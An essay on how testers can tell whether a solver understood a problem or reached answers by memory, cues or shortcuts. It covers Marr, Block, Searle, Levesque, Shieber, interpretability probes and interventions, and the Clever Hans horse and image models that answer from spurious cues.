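# How to tell whether a solver understood a problem or reached the answer some other way

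## What it means to ask how a solver reached its answer

People who test pupils, animals or machines often want to know how the solver reached an answer, as well as whether the answer is right. A teacher wants to know whether a pupil understands long division or memorised last year's paper. A hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays wants to know whether the program detects the disease or some mark on the film that usually comes with it. Both are asking about the process, the steps by which a solver gets from a problem to an answer, and the answer itself is often poor evidence of those steps.

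Suppose an examiner reads out 207 + 86 and then four possible answers, 281, 293, 304 and 312. Four pupils tick 293, so their answer sheets are identical, but each reached the answer differently. Anna had the same sum last week and remembers the result. Ben picks up, without quite realising it, that the examiner's voice drops when she reads the right option. Clara adds only the last digits, gets 13, and ticks the one option that ends in 3. Tom adds in columns: 7 and 6 make 13, so he writes 3 and carries 1, then 8 and 1 make 9, and the 2 comes down unchanged.

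Small changes to the test would reveal how the pupils differ. Anna could not answer 208 + 86. Ben could not answer if the examiner didn't know the answer. If 283 replaced 281 among the options, Clara could not choose between two of them. Anna's memory works like a very short lookup table, a stored list that pairs each question with its answer. Ben relies on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the cases tested but has no dependable connection with it. Clara uses a heuristic, a simple rule that gives a right or nearly right answer over a limited range of cases. Her rule is true of addition but incomplete, whereas Ben's cue has nothing to do with numbers.

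### What is computed, and how

The neuroscientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), used a supermarket cash register to distinguish three levels of explanation. The most abstract level concerns what the register computes and why. It adds, because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, two piles paid for separately come to the same total as one, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions define addition, whatever numerals the machine uses. The second level concerns how the register adds. The designer chooses a way of writing numbers and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure such as starting from the right and carrying. The third level is the physical device.

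The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr notes that a child who adds from right to left and carries may follow the same algorithm as the register, although one has a brain and the other has wires and transistors. Anna and Tom, by contrast, have the same kind of hardware and produce the same output but use different procedures.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote about weak and strong equivalence between procedures, and the philosopher David Buller defines both exactly in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if their intermediate states also match. Each state S that a system passes through when running one procedure must correspond to exactly one state f(S) in the other, and whenever the first procedure moves from S₁ to S₂, the second must move from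 f(S₁) to f(S₂).

Buller takes his illustration from another philosopher, Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. The formula (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n fits, since the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. But the program might instead finish by adding 2n − n where the formula adds n. No input will ever tell the two programs apart, yet they pass through different states. (A tester who stopped at 5 would have made a more ordinary mistake and concluded that the machine returns whatever it receives. There, one more question would have helped.)

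Flanagan was inclined to accept both formulas as explanations of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects that they are incompatible accounts of what happens inside it, so at most one is true. He is surely right when the question is about process. He adds that if one algorithm for a task exists, indefinitely many do, so the same problem arises for any task an algorithm can perform.

Buller warns against settling such cases by preferring the simpler or more efficient procedure, and cites a memory experiment that Saul Sternberg published in 1966. Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits, waited two seconds, then showed a single digit and asked whether it had been on the list. People took longer over longer lists, so they were apparently scanning the list in memory. An efficient scan would stop at the match, so people would respond faster to digits in some positions than in others.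 Sternberg found no such effect. People seem to have scanned the whole list even after reaching the matching digit. Their answers alone would have fitted either kind of scan, and only the timing was evidence against the efficient one.

### What counts as understanding

Even a full account of the procedure doesn't settle whether the solver understands the problem. Tom may carry the 1 because a teacher told him to, with no idea that it stands for a ten. He would get every sum right, but many people would hesitate to say that he understands addition. Broadly, to understand a subject is to grasp how its parts depend on one another, in a way that lets the solver handle new cases. Philosophers disagree about the details, and the details affect which test one should use.

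*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) summarises Jonathan Kvanvig's view that to understand is to grasp the explanatory and conceptual links between items of information. Stephen Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, shows what this adds to knowledge with the example of someone who trusts a calculator that 207 + 86 = 293. This person knows a truth. If he is told that it is a necessary truth, he knows another, but he still does not see why the total could not be otherwise. He lacks a view of how some changes lead, or fail to lead, to other changes. The natural test is a what-if question, such as which digits of the total would change if 207 became 217.

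Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is true can explain the reason, draw the relevant distinctions and reach correct conclusions about similar cases. In an example that Grimm discusses, a person accepts from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because of the way modern farms make animals suffer. Asked about fish, or about animals reared in better conditions, this person may have no answer. Hills concludes that knowing the reason for something falls short of understanding it. On her view, a tester should ask for an explanation and then move to cases the solver hasn't been coached on. Grimm replies that a person can know a reason either by accepting a sentence that states it or by seeing how the fact depends on it, and that the second kind of knowledge does amount to understanding. The dispute makes little difference to the tester, because both sides would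 ask the same follow-up questions.

The more important question is whether good performance constitutes understanding or is only a sign of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One uses a table of measurements and scores 83% on a test. The other computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76%. If performance on this test constitutes understanding, the program with the table understands better. If understanding consists in having the right internal model, the scores are only indirect evidence, and the program with the formula understands better because it contains the relation between time and distance. Someone who defines understanding as an ability can also favour the formula, by asking about a time that is missing from the table. But no finite set of questions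 can establish how far an ability extends, and Chen and colleagues give this as one reason to examine how a program works internally.

David Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes an account meant to fit machines as well as people. A solver understands some property of a system when it contains a model that tracks real regularities in the system and yields reliable predictions from them. A regularity is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a plain list and predicts better than chance. In symbols, a hypothesis H compresses the data D when

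L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(D) is the length in bits of the data written out in full, L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the length of whatever remains to be specified once the hypothesis is in hand. Addition is an extreme case. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries. Column addition needs the hundred sums of one digit with another and a rule for carrying, and it also works for numbers that are not in the table.

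Pure memorisation is at the bottom of Freeborn's scale, because a memorising solver has to store more for every new fact. The rest of the scale is a matter of degree. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict the position of Mars by interpolating between his observations, Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. The corresponding test is whether the solver also succeeds on new data from the same system. Compression is not enough, though, because a shortcut compresses too. Ben's rule of ticking whichever option the examiner's voice drops on is shorter than the rules of arithmetic. Freeborn therefore also requires that the regularity still hold when conditions change.

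None of these accounts requires the solver to work as people do. A machine that adds in binary turns 207 into 11001111 and 86 into 1010110, adds them to get 100100101, and converts that back to 293. Tom would not recognise any of the intermediate steps, but the procedure meets every condition that Marr's shoppers impose, and it works for any pair of numbers. Showing that a solver uses an unfamiliar process therefore does not show that it lacks understanding. A process counts against understanding when it ignores the structure of the problem, as Ben's does, even though his process is familiar.

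### Neural networks

The question is hard to answer in practice for neural networks, programs whose makers do not write the procedure themselves. A network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. In Freeborn's example, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels enters the network as 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds constants and applies a simple function to the results, commonly one that replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers the network computes internally for a given input are called its activations.

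An automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. Researchers then measure the network on test data, examples that were not in the training data. A large language model is a network trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. Training specifies what the network should output but not how it should produce that output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the interpretability gap as the difference between what such models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. The paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to close this gap by studying the internal workings of networks.

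Researchers describe those workings in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern of activations that represents something, such as a disease or a number. A feature seldom corresponds to a single unit of the network, and many researchers now think that each feature is spread across many units and overlaps with others. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one procedure.

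Beckmann and Queloz use these terms to distinguish three kinds of understanding in language models, all based on the idea that to understand is to grasp connections. Conceptual understanding consists in having a feature that unites the many appearances of one thing. Their example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active for pictures of the bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. State-of-the-world understanding consists in links between features that record contingent facts, such as Michael Jordan being a basketball player, and that are updated as the facts change. Principled understanding consists in having a compact circuit that replaces a store of memorised cases, much as column addition replaces a memorised table of sums. Sceptics of the connections account will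 not find all of this persuasive, but the scheme gives investigators something to look for. It also allows for a model that has one kind of understanding without another, or that uses crude and sophisticated mechanisms side by side on the same task.

### Three kinds of check

An investigator can change the problem or its circumstances, ask the solver for its method, or examine and alter the solver's internals.

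Changing the problem can show which procedure a solver used if the possible procedures give different answers on some problem we can test. In an experiment that Freeborn describes, the psychologist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It did well on nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. Testing it only on the same even numbers would have hidden the fault. Test data from the same source as the training data generally have this weakness, because a shortcut that works on one will usually work on the other. Errors can also help identify the procedure. If Tom ever answers 283, for example, he has probably forgotten to carry. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded, mainly from evidence of this sort, that the brain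 does not use their first algorithm for matching the images from the two eyes. They replaced the algorithm but kept their account of what it has to compute.

The time a solver takes also depends on how it reaches its answer. In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a calculator might take longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet be especially fast for the logarithm of 1. Explaining this requires a description of the calculator's method, including whether its makers stored some results in advance. Inferring a method from timing is less reliable with people. Buller argues that timings can favour one procedure over another only if each type of computational state corresponds to a particular type of brain state.

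Asking is easy, and with people it often works. Tom, for example, would say that he carried the 1. But a description of a method is another output, and the solver may produce it by a different process from the one that gave the answer. Ben could sincerely say that he worked the sum out. A language model can likewise describe the schoolbook method after adding in a different way.

Examining internals is the most direct check, and it is unusually practical for neural networks because a researcher can record every activation. One common tool is the probe, a small model trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it, just as Anna may know how to carry but answer from memory. Researchers test whether the network uses it with an intervention, a deliberate change to a solver's internal state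 to see whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual forms: ablation removes a part, patching replaces activations with those from another run, and steering pushes activations in a chosen direction. When Templeton and colleagues steered the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

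That result shows that the feature causally affects what the model writes about the bridge. It does not show every step from question to answer, and an investigator who does not know what the solver is computing may not recognise those steps even with every activation recorded. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that careful tests of a network's behaviour, especially in the odd cases where it fails, suggest which mechanisms are worth looking for inside it.

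## Whether right answers alone could ever show understanding

An examiner who suspects that Anna is remembering her answers can keep giving her new sums. Philosophers have long disputed whether enough right answers would ever show that a solver understands, and the best-known version of the dispute concerns conversation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine does well if the judge cannot tell which is which.

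Some philosophers hold that doing well on Turing's test would be enough to show intelligence. Daniel Dennett was one of them, and he challenged anyone to improve on the test. Stuart Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) explains the attraction of this view by comparing fluency in Italian with a bad cold. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a cold requires a germ as well as symptoms. But if someone has talked to you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say that he is only faking fluency. People who accept Turing's test think intelligence is like fluency, while those who reject it think intelligence requires something besides behavior, as a cold requires a germ.

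### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He strengthens the opposing view, that behaviour alone settles the question, before attacking it. Human judges are easy to fool, so he drops the judge and supposes that someone has defined what counts as a sensible reply. He also speaks of a capacity to reply sensibly, because a clever person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has that capacity. On the strengthened view, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, which seems hard to fake.

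Block then describes a machine that has the capacity. Because English has a finite number of words, there is a finite number of series of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps the ones that read as conversations in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might choose the ones that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. When a questioner types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the questioner types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

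Block imagines a machine that replies sensibly for an hour, whatever anyone types. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for exactly that point in the conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that no capacity for sensible replies is enough to make something intelligent.

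He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules intelligence out, and he admits he cannot say what richer processing has to be like. He allows that an intelligent solver might work differently from people. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they traded with us and wrote for our journals but turned out to process information quite differently.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour makes it unintelligent and that its internal processes are irrelevant. Block had considered one complaint about the machine's behaviour, that it could not discuss this week's news, and answered that an intelligent castaway could not either.

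### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle had already argued for a stronger conclusion. His targets were programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether he ate the hamburger, although the story does not mention whether he did.

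Searle imagines himself locked in a room with two batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching one batch with the other by the shapes of the symbols. He then receives a third batch, with more rules for choosing which shapes to hand back. The people outside call the first batch a script (background information about such things as restaurants), the second a story, the third questions, and the shapes he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, which he understands, but he answers the Chinese questions only by following the rules about shapes.

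Searle concludes that running a program is never sufficient for understanding, because a person could carry out any program without understanding anything. He insists that this goes beyond the point that different procedures can give the same answers. Block, by contrast, objects to one very crude procedure, and a better one might satisfy him. If Searle is right, even a full description of the program would not show that a solver understands. One would also have to know whether the physical system has causal powers like those of a brain.

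The most common response, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. The whole system understands Chinese, on this view, although the man does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese.

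Defenders of the reply can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, with little contact between them. Searle says this begs the question, because the only reason to believe in the second system is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that a stomach also has inputs and outputs and can be described as running a program, yet nobody thinks it understands. But Searle also begs the question, because he assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing in him does, which his opponents deny. They would expect the man to report sincerely that he knows no Chinese.

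Another objection is that we know other people understand Chinese only from their behaviour, so we should judge a machine the same way. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. That may be a fair reply in philosophy, but it doesn't give a tester a way to check for understanding.

### The argument from size

Whether a man who memorised the book would still know no Chinese depends on what is in the book. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque observes that nobody knows what such a book would contain, so he replaces Chinese with addition. A man who cannot add sits in a room, receives a list of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to hand back the total.

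Levesque's first book is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The man uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until he reaches the total, which he copies out. He is clearly not adding, which seems to support Searle. But each of the twenty numbers has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ totals.

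A smaller table would not help. Suppose it covered 10²⁰ of the possible lists, which Levesque considered about the limit of what anyone could build. The chance that it would include a randomly drawn list is 1 in 10¹⁸⁰.

Levesque's second book is a short pamphlet on column addition, with the hundred sums of single digits and instructions for carrying. He argues that a man who memorised it would have learned to add lists of this kind, even if he had never heard of addition. Searle's answer to the systems reply therefore fails for this book, and it works for the first book only because we are imagining something that cannot exist.

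Block had anticipated the objection that the machine would be too large to build. He estimated, with admittedly arbitrary figures, that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ recorded strings. He replied that he was refuting a claim about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He also considered a revised definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an explosion in the resources required. He said that anyone who adopts this definition accepts his point, because it puts a condition on the internal process.

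Shieber agrees with Block on both points but argues that a test of behaviour can still show that a solver meets the condition. His argument has a statistical part and a physical part.

The statistical part resembles throwing darts at random at a board of which some unknown fraction is red. If three quarters of many darts land on red, the red area is very unlikely to be less than half the board. Similarly, suppose a solver can deal with less than half of all possible questions, and a tester draws k questions at random. The probability that the solver gets more than three quarters of them right is less than

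e^(−k/16).

The chance is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A modest number of randomly chosen questions can therefore support a conclusion about all the unasked ones.

The physical part concerns how much storage a table of all those answers would need. English is so predictable that each extra character adds only about one bit, which doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber takes 10²⁰⁰ bits as a generous upper limit on what the universe can store. Since 10²⁰⁰ is roughly 2⁶⁷⁰, a table covering conversations of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would use all of that storage. People speak that many words in less than a minute. Even if the limit were 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a table for conversations of about 800 words would reach it.

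The argument depends on how the tester chooses the questions. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which someone asks only what the machine's builders have prepared it for. An onlooker cannot tell this from a real test. An exam made of published questions has the same problem if the solver has had a chance to memorise them. The tester also cannot allow the solver outside help, since Jones would pass any chess test that let him relay moves.

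When these conditions hold, right answers show that the solver is using some method far more compact than a table of all the answers.

### Which compact method

Right answers do not show which method the solver used. Levesque describes several that would work for his lists. One adds the digits two at a time, using a 100-by-100 table of sums. Another treats each ten-digit number as a single digit and uses a device that stores the sum of every pair. He calls all of these addition, which is reasonable for his purposes, but a teacher who wants to know what Tom is doing would want to distinguish them. Methods of multiplication differ even more. The school method takes about n² steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, while one that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962 takes about n^1.58.

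A compact method can also be wrong in some cases. Suppose a man adds lists of twenty numbers correctly, except that he has learned the wrong carry for columns that total 170 or more. He would fail on about three random lists in a trillion. A tester could ask a million random questions and almost certainly find no errors, although a single list of numbers made up entirely of nines would expose the mistake.

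Partial methods have much more room in conversation, since there is no exact standard for a sensible reply and people often give poor ones. Block suggested that a machine might do as well as most people with a fairly small set of recorded conversations and some tricks, which he took from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed that his father was afraid of everybody, the program would return a question about what else came to mind when he thought of his father. Levesque thinks it ludicrous that trickery could cope with unrestricted conversation in Chinese if it cannot cope with twenty numbers, and he concludes that Turing was right. His case is good against tables, and against crude tricks in long conversations, but less convincing against a large collection of good, though imperfect, rules. Shieber makes the weaker claim that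 Block's objection fails and that some other objection might succeed.

A language test proposed in 2012 shows why right answers may not be enough to establish understanding. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* describes the test, for which Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster" and the same sentence with "slower". The solver has to say which vehicle "it" refers to. The best program in a 2016 competition got 58% right, hardly better than guessing. By 2021 language models were scoring about 97% on one set, roughly as well as people. That was too high for guessing, but a model could still answer the example with "faster" merely because sports cars and speed often occur together in text. When researchers gave models only complete pairs from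 a larger collection, and required both answers to be right, the models did much worse than people.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a common view that language models are practical approximations to Block's machine and rely on counts of which words follow which. They reject this view as a general account because of the features and circuits that researchers have found inside the models.

### Pictures or statements

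Psychologists had faced the same problem in studying people. In the 1970s they disagreed about what a person stores when picturing a scene. Some thought people store something like a picture, with a spatial layout. Others thought they store a set of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, in the same format they use for verbal information. John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the matter. A claim about what people store predicts nothing unless it is combined with a claim about the processes that work on it. Very different representations can yield the same predictions if the processes can be chosen freely.

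To illustrate this, Anderson defended a deliberately crude picture theory. A person might, for example, remember a chess position as several overlapping arrays of coloured dots, with strings of words attached, such as a note that the knight attacks the king. Critics had objected that people can call up an image by its meaning ("my living room"), which would be odd if they had to search through raw pictures. Anderson's theory easily accounts for this because the words work as labels.

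There is a general recipe for constructing such rivals. Suppose that, according to one theory, a process P changes a mental state s into P(s). Choose any reversible code f. According to the rival theory, the person stores f(s) instead, and uses a process P′ that decodes it, applies P and encodes the result:

P′(f(s)) = f(P(s)).

The two theories predict the same answer to every question. For instance, s might be a sum in ordinary numerals and f(s) the same sum in binary.

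Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support his conclusion. Hayes-Roth lists several fallacies, including the assumption that a reversible code connects the states of rival theories. This objection is serious because such a code may not exist. A picture of a table shows how far the cup is from the plate, but the statement that the cup is to the left of the plate does not, and no code can recover a distance that the person never stored. A question about the distance would then distinguish the two theories.

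Even where a reversible code exists, decoding and encoding are extra work that should take time, so response times were an obvious thing to measure. *Theories of Mental Representation*, a textbook chapter, describes how Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues used them in 1978 to study how people scan mental images. People took longer to scan between points that were further apart, as a picture theory would lead us to expect. Someone who favors propositions can explain the result by supposing that people work through more of them when the distance is greater, but nothing about propositions in general would have suggested it beforehand.

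Errors can help too. Tom forgot a carry and got 283, which is ten short, whereas a machine that adds in binary and loses one carry might get 277, which is sixteen short. A theorist could still add assumptions to explain any pattern of times and errors, so Anderson is right that behaviour never strictly proves a theory of this kind. But each added assumption leads to further predictions, which the next experiment can test. Anderson also allowed that simplicity and efficiency might narrow the choice of theory, and that decisive physiological data could settle it. Researchers can record all of a neural network's activations, but more than one algorithm may still fit them.

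### The case for looking inside

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4, a language model, a wide range of tasks inspired by psychological research on intelligence, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. Alex Grzankowski argues in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (2024) that their method cannot support this conclusion.

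One of Grzankowski's reasons is that a test good enough for people is not automatically good enough for a language model. When a child passes a test that adults pass by thinking, we infer that the child is thinking too. That inference is sound because we already know, from evolutionary biology and from studying brains, that children resemble adults in the relevant ways. We know something similar about crows, though less. A language model shares no such history with us, and it has trained on a vast amount of text from the internet. Grzankowski accepts that a machine could still be intelligent in an alien way.

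Grzankowski also argues that flexible replies may be mimicry. He borrows an example from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which a very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Unlike Block's machine, the octopus has no fixed script. But it does not know English, and Grzankowski's explanation is that the meaning of the signals plays no part in how it handles them.

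To explain how a physical system could do that, he turns to the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose a state in an animal's brain reliably occurs when fruit hangs overhead. If the animal learns to reach up whenever the state occurs, and learns this because the state indicates fruit, then the state represents fruit and its meaning helps explain the reaching. Training could in principle give a network states of this kind. Grzankowski thinks language models are making progress in this direction, and that the evidence has to come from studying their internals.

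The first reason is stronger. The second depends on a theory of meaning that Dennett's side doesn't have to accept, and they could fairly ask what the octopus would get wrong. If it would eventually fail to advise a castaway on some new problem with coconuts, better questions would show that it doesn't know English. If it would never fail at anything, they would see no reason to deny that it does.

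Even people who think behaviour is enough to show understanding have a reason to look inside a solver. They mean all the behaviour the solver is capable of, and a tester sees only a sample. Correct answers to random questions show that the solver would get most other random questions right. They are little evidence of how it would handle rare cases, such as the column of nines, or changed conditions. Knowing the solver's procedure can show a tester where to expect failure in those cases. A tester who chooses questions well can sometimes discover the procedure from behaviour alone. Grzankowski grants this in the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators discovered its real method by changing who asked the questions and what the horse could see.

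## Clever Hans and image models that answer from the wrong cue

In 1904, in a courtyard in the north of Berlin, a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic in front of visitors. His owner, a retired mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked for the sum of 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to read, spell, tell the time and know which note to remove from a discord. Many visitors ruled out fraud because von Osten charged no fee and Hans answered some other people when his owner was away.

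That autumn Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist in Berlin, tested the horse with his colleague Carl Stumpf. As Pfungst (1911) explains in *Clever Hans*, he planned to first test whether Hans could answer when nobody present knew the answer. If Hans failed, he must be getting help from people, and Pfungst would block the horse's senses one at a time to find out how. Hans ignored most strangers, so Pfungst had to befriend him before the tests could start.

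### Removing one source at a time

Pfungst first tested Hans with number cards. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when no person could see the card. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of test so that tiredness or stubbornness would affect both. In one series with von Osten as questioner, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that von Osten had not seen, then tapped 8 once von Osten had seen the card.

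To test Hans's addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another. Neither man heard the other's number, so only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 of 31 right.

A spelling test makes it hard to believe the explanation Hans's admirers gave for such failures, which was that he could tell when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for that person. Hans spelled by tapping the row and position of each letter on von Osten's chart. Pfungst, who had learned the positions of only *a* and *s*, asked him to spell "Arm", "Rom" and "Hans". Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong, so the admirers' explanation would require him to lose and regain respect for Pfungst within a single word.

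Hans did just as well when the questioner neither spoke the question nor put it into words silently, so the help had to come while he was tapping. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. In 35 tests Hans could not see the questioner, who knew the answer, and he was right 6% of the time. In 56 tests he could see the questioner and was right 89% of the time. He wore the blinders in both sets of tests, so discomfort from them does not explain the difference.

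In an earlier attempt with smaller blinders, Hans strained to see round them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether he had succeeded. Hans was right in 72% of those doubtful tests, but in only 24% of the 25 in which he definitely could not see. Several observers had made the mistake of counting doubtful tests as tests without sight. Anyone who did so here would have put his score without sight at about 53% and concluded that he didn't need to see anyone.

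### A movement of the head

Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking Hans to tap a number, questioners tended to lean forward slightly to watch his hoof, and when they did, Hans began tapping. As he reached the number they expected, they relaxed and their heads jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped. They did not know they were doing this, and Pfungst had done it himself for some time before he noticed.

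Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. When he leaned forward slightly, Hans began tapping, whether or not anyone had asked a question. Lowering only his head slightly was enough in 29 of 30 tests. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed leaning forward until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. When he kept his head and body upright, Hans did not respond, whatever the question. Pfungst and his colleagues also used stopwatches to check that the questioner's head moved before the horse stopped. The results were clear for most questioners but less so for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. Pfungst rightly gave more weight to his own ability to control the tapping.

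The cue also explained behaviour that had looked intelligent. Hans tapped faster the further a questioner leaned forward, and von Osten leaned further for large numbers. Hans therefore tapped faster when the answer was large, which had looked as if he wanted to get a long job over with. When von Osten sent him to fetch a coloured cloth from a row, Hans went in the direction his owner was facing. In 73% of his 63 mistakes he went to the cloth next to the right one, whereas confusing colours would have produced a different pattern of mistakes.

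Pfungst took the horse's part in the laboratory. He asked 25 people to concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand until he saw a signal. All but two gave one, a head movement seldom larger than a millimetre. He could tell whether someone was adding 3 and 2 or 2 and 3. He also made the horse's typical mistake of being off by one. He once stopped at 3 when the person had thought of 4, and the person had separately noted feeling too tense to get beyond 3. People who began with their heads tilted back moved them forward instead of up. Pfungst concluded that the head moves towards whatever position takes least effort when concentration ends. The signal thus came from an ordinary human habit, and von Osten need not have trained anyone to give it.

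Later accounts often get the cue slightly wrong. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, attributes the horse's success to subtle facial expressions. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back on Hans and still stop the horse's tapping, because Hans was responding to the movement of the questioner's head.

### Why the first investigation missed it

In September 1904, a group of thirteen men, including Stumpf, two zoologists and a circus manager, examined Hans to find out whether anyone was cheating. Some watched von Osten's head, others his eyes or one of his hands, while the circus manager watched his behaviour as a whole. They saw no signals. Their report ruled out tricks, and also unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar".

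They were looking for the signals that animal trainers use, which are much larger. Von Osten's pacing also hid his smaller movements. Stumpf later admitted that he had expected a faint whisper, if anything, because he could not believe a horse would see a movement that an expert had missed.

Their tests also failed to rule out cues from people other than von Osten. In one series, another man asked the questions while von Osten crouched behind him, out of the horse's sight. Hans did well, which seemed to clear von Osten, but the new questioner knew the answers and could give the same cue. Five other tests came closer to ruling out cues. Hans was given a number while von Osten was away, and von Osten then returned and asked Hans to do some arithmetic with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. Pfungst thought Hans might have been responding to someone in the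 group who still had that number in mind.

Pfungst removed one suspected source of information and compared the result with a test that was otherwise the same. This can show that a solver depends on the source, but it doesn't identify the cue. The blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, but Pfungst learned what Hans was looking at only by watching people and then making their movements himself.

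### From horses to photographs of horses

Image-recognition programs can also get the right answer from the wrong cue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named such programs after the horse. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes their best-known example, a winning program in PASCAL VOC, a competition to recognise objects in photographs. Many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, which the program used to recognise horses. The organisers and competitors did not notice for years. Researchers found the problem with a method that shows which parts of a picture influenced the answer.

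Shortcuts matter more in medicine. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee reported that programs for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays had learned shortcuts instead of signs of the disease. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several studies of medical programs that relied on traces of the hospital, the equipment or the patient's background.

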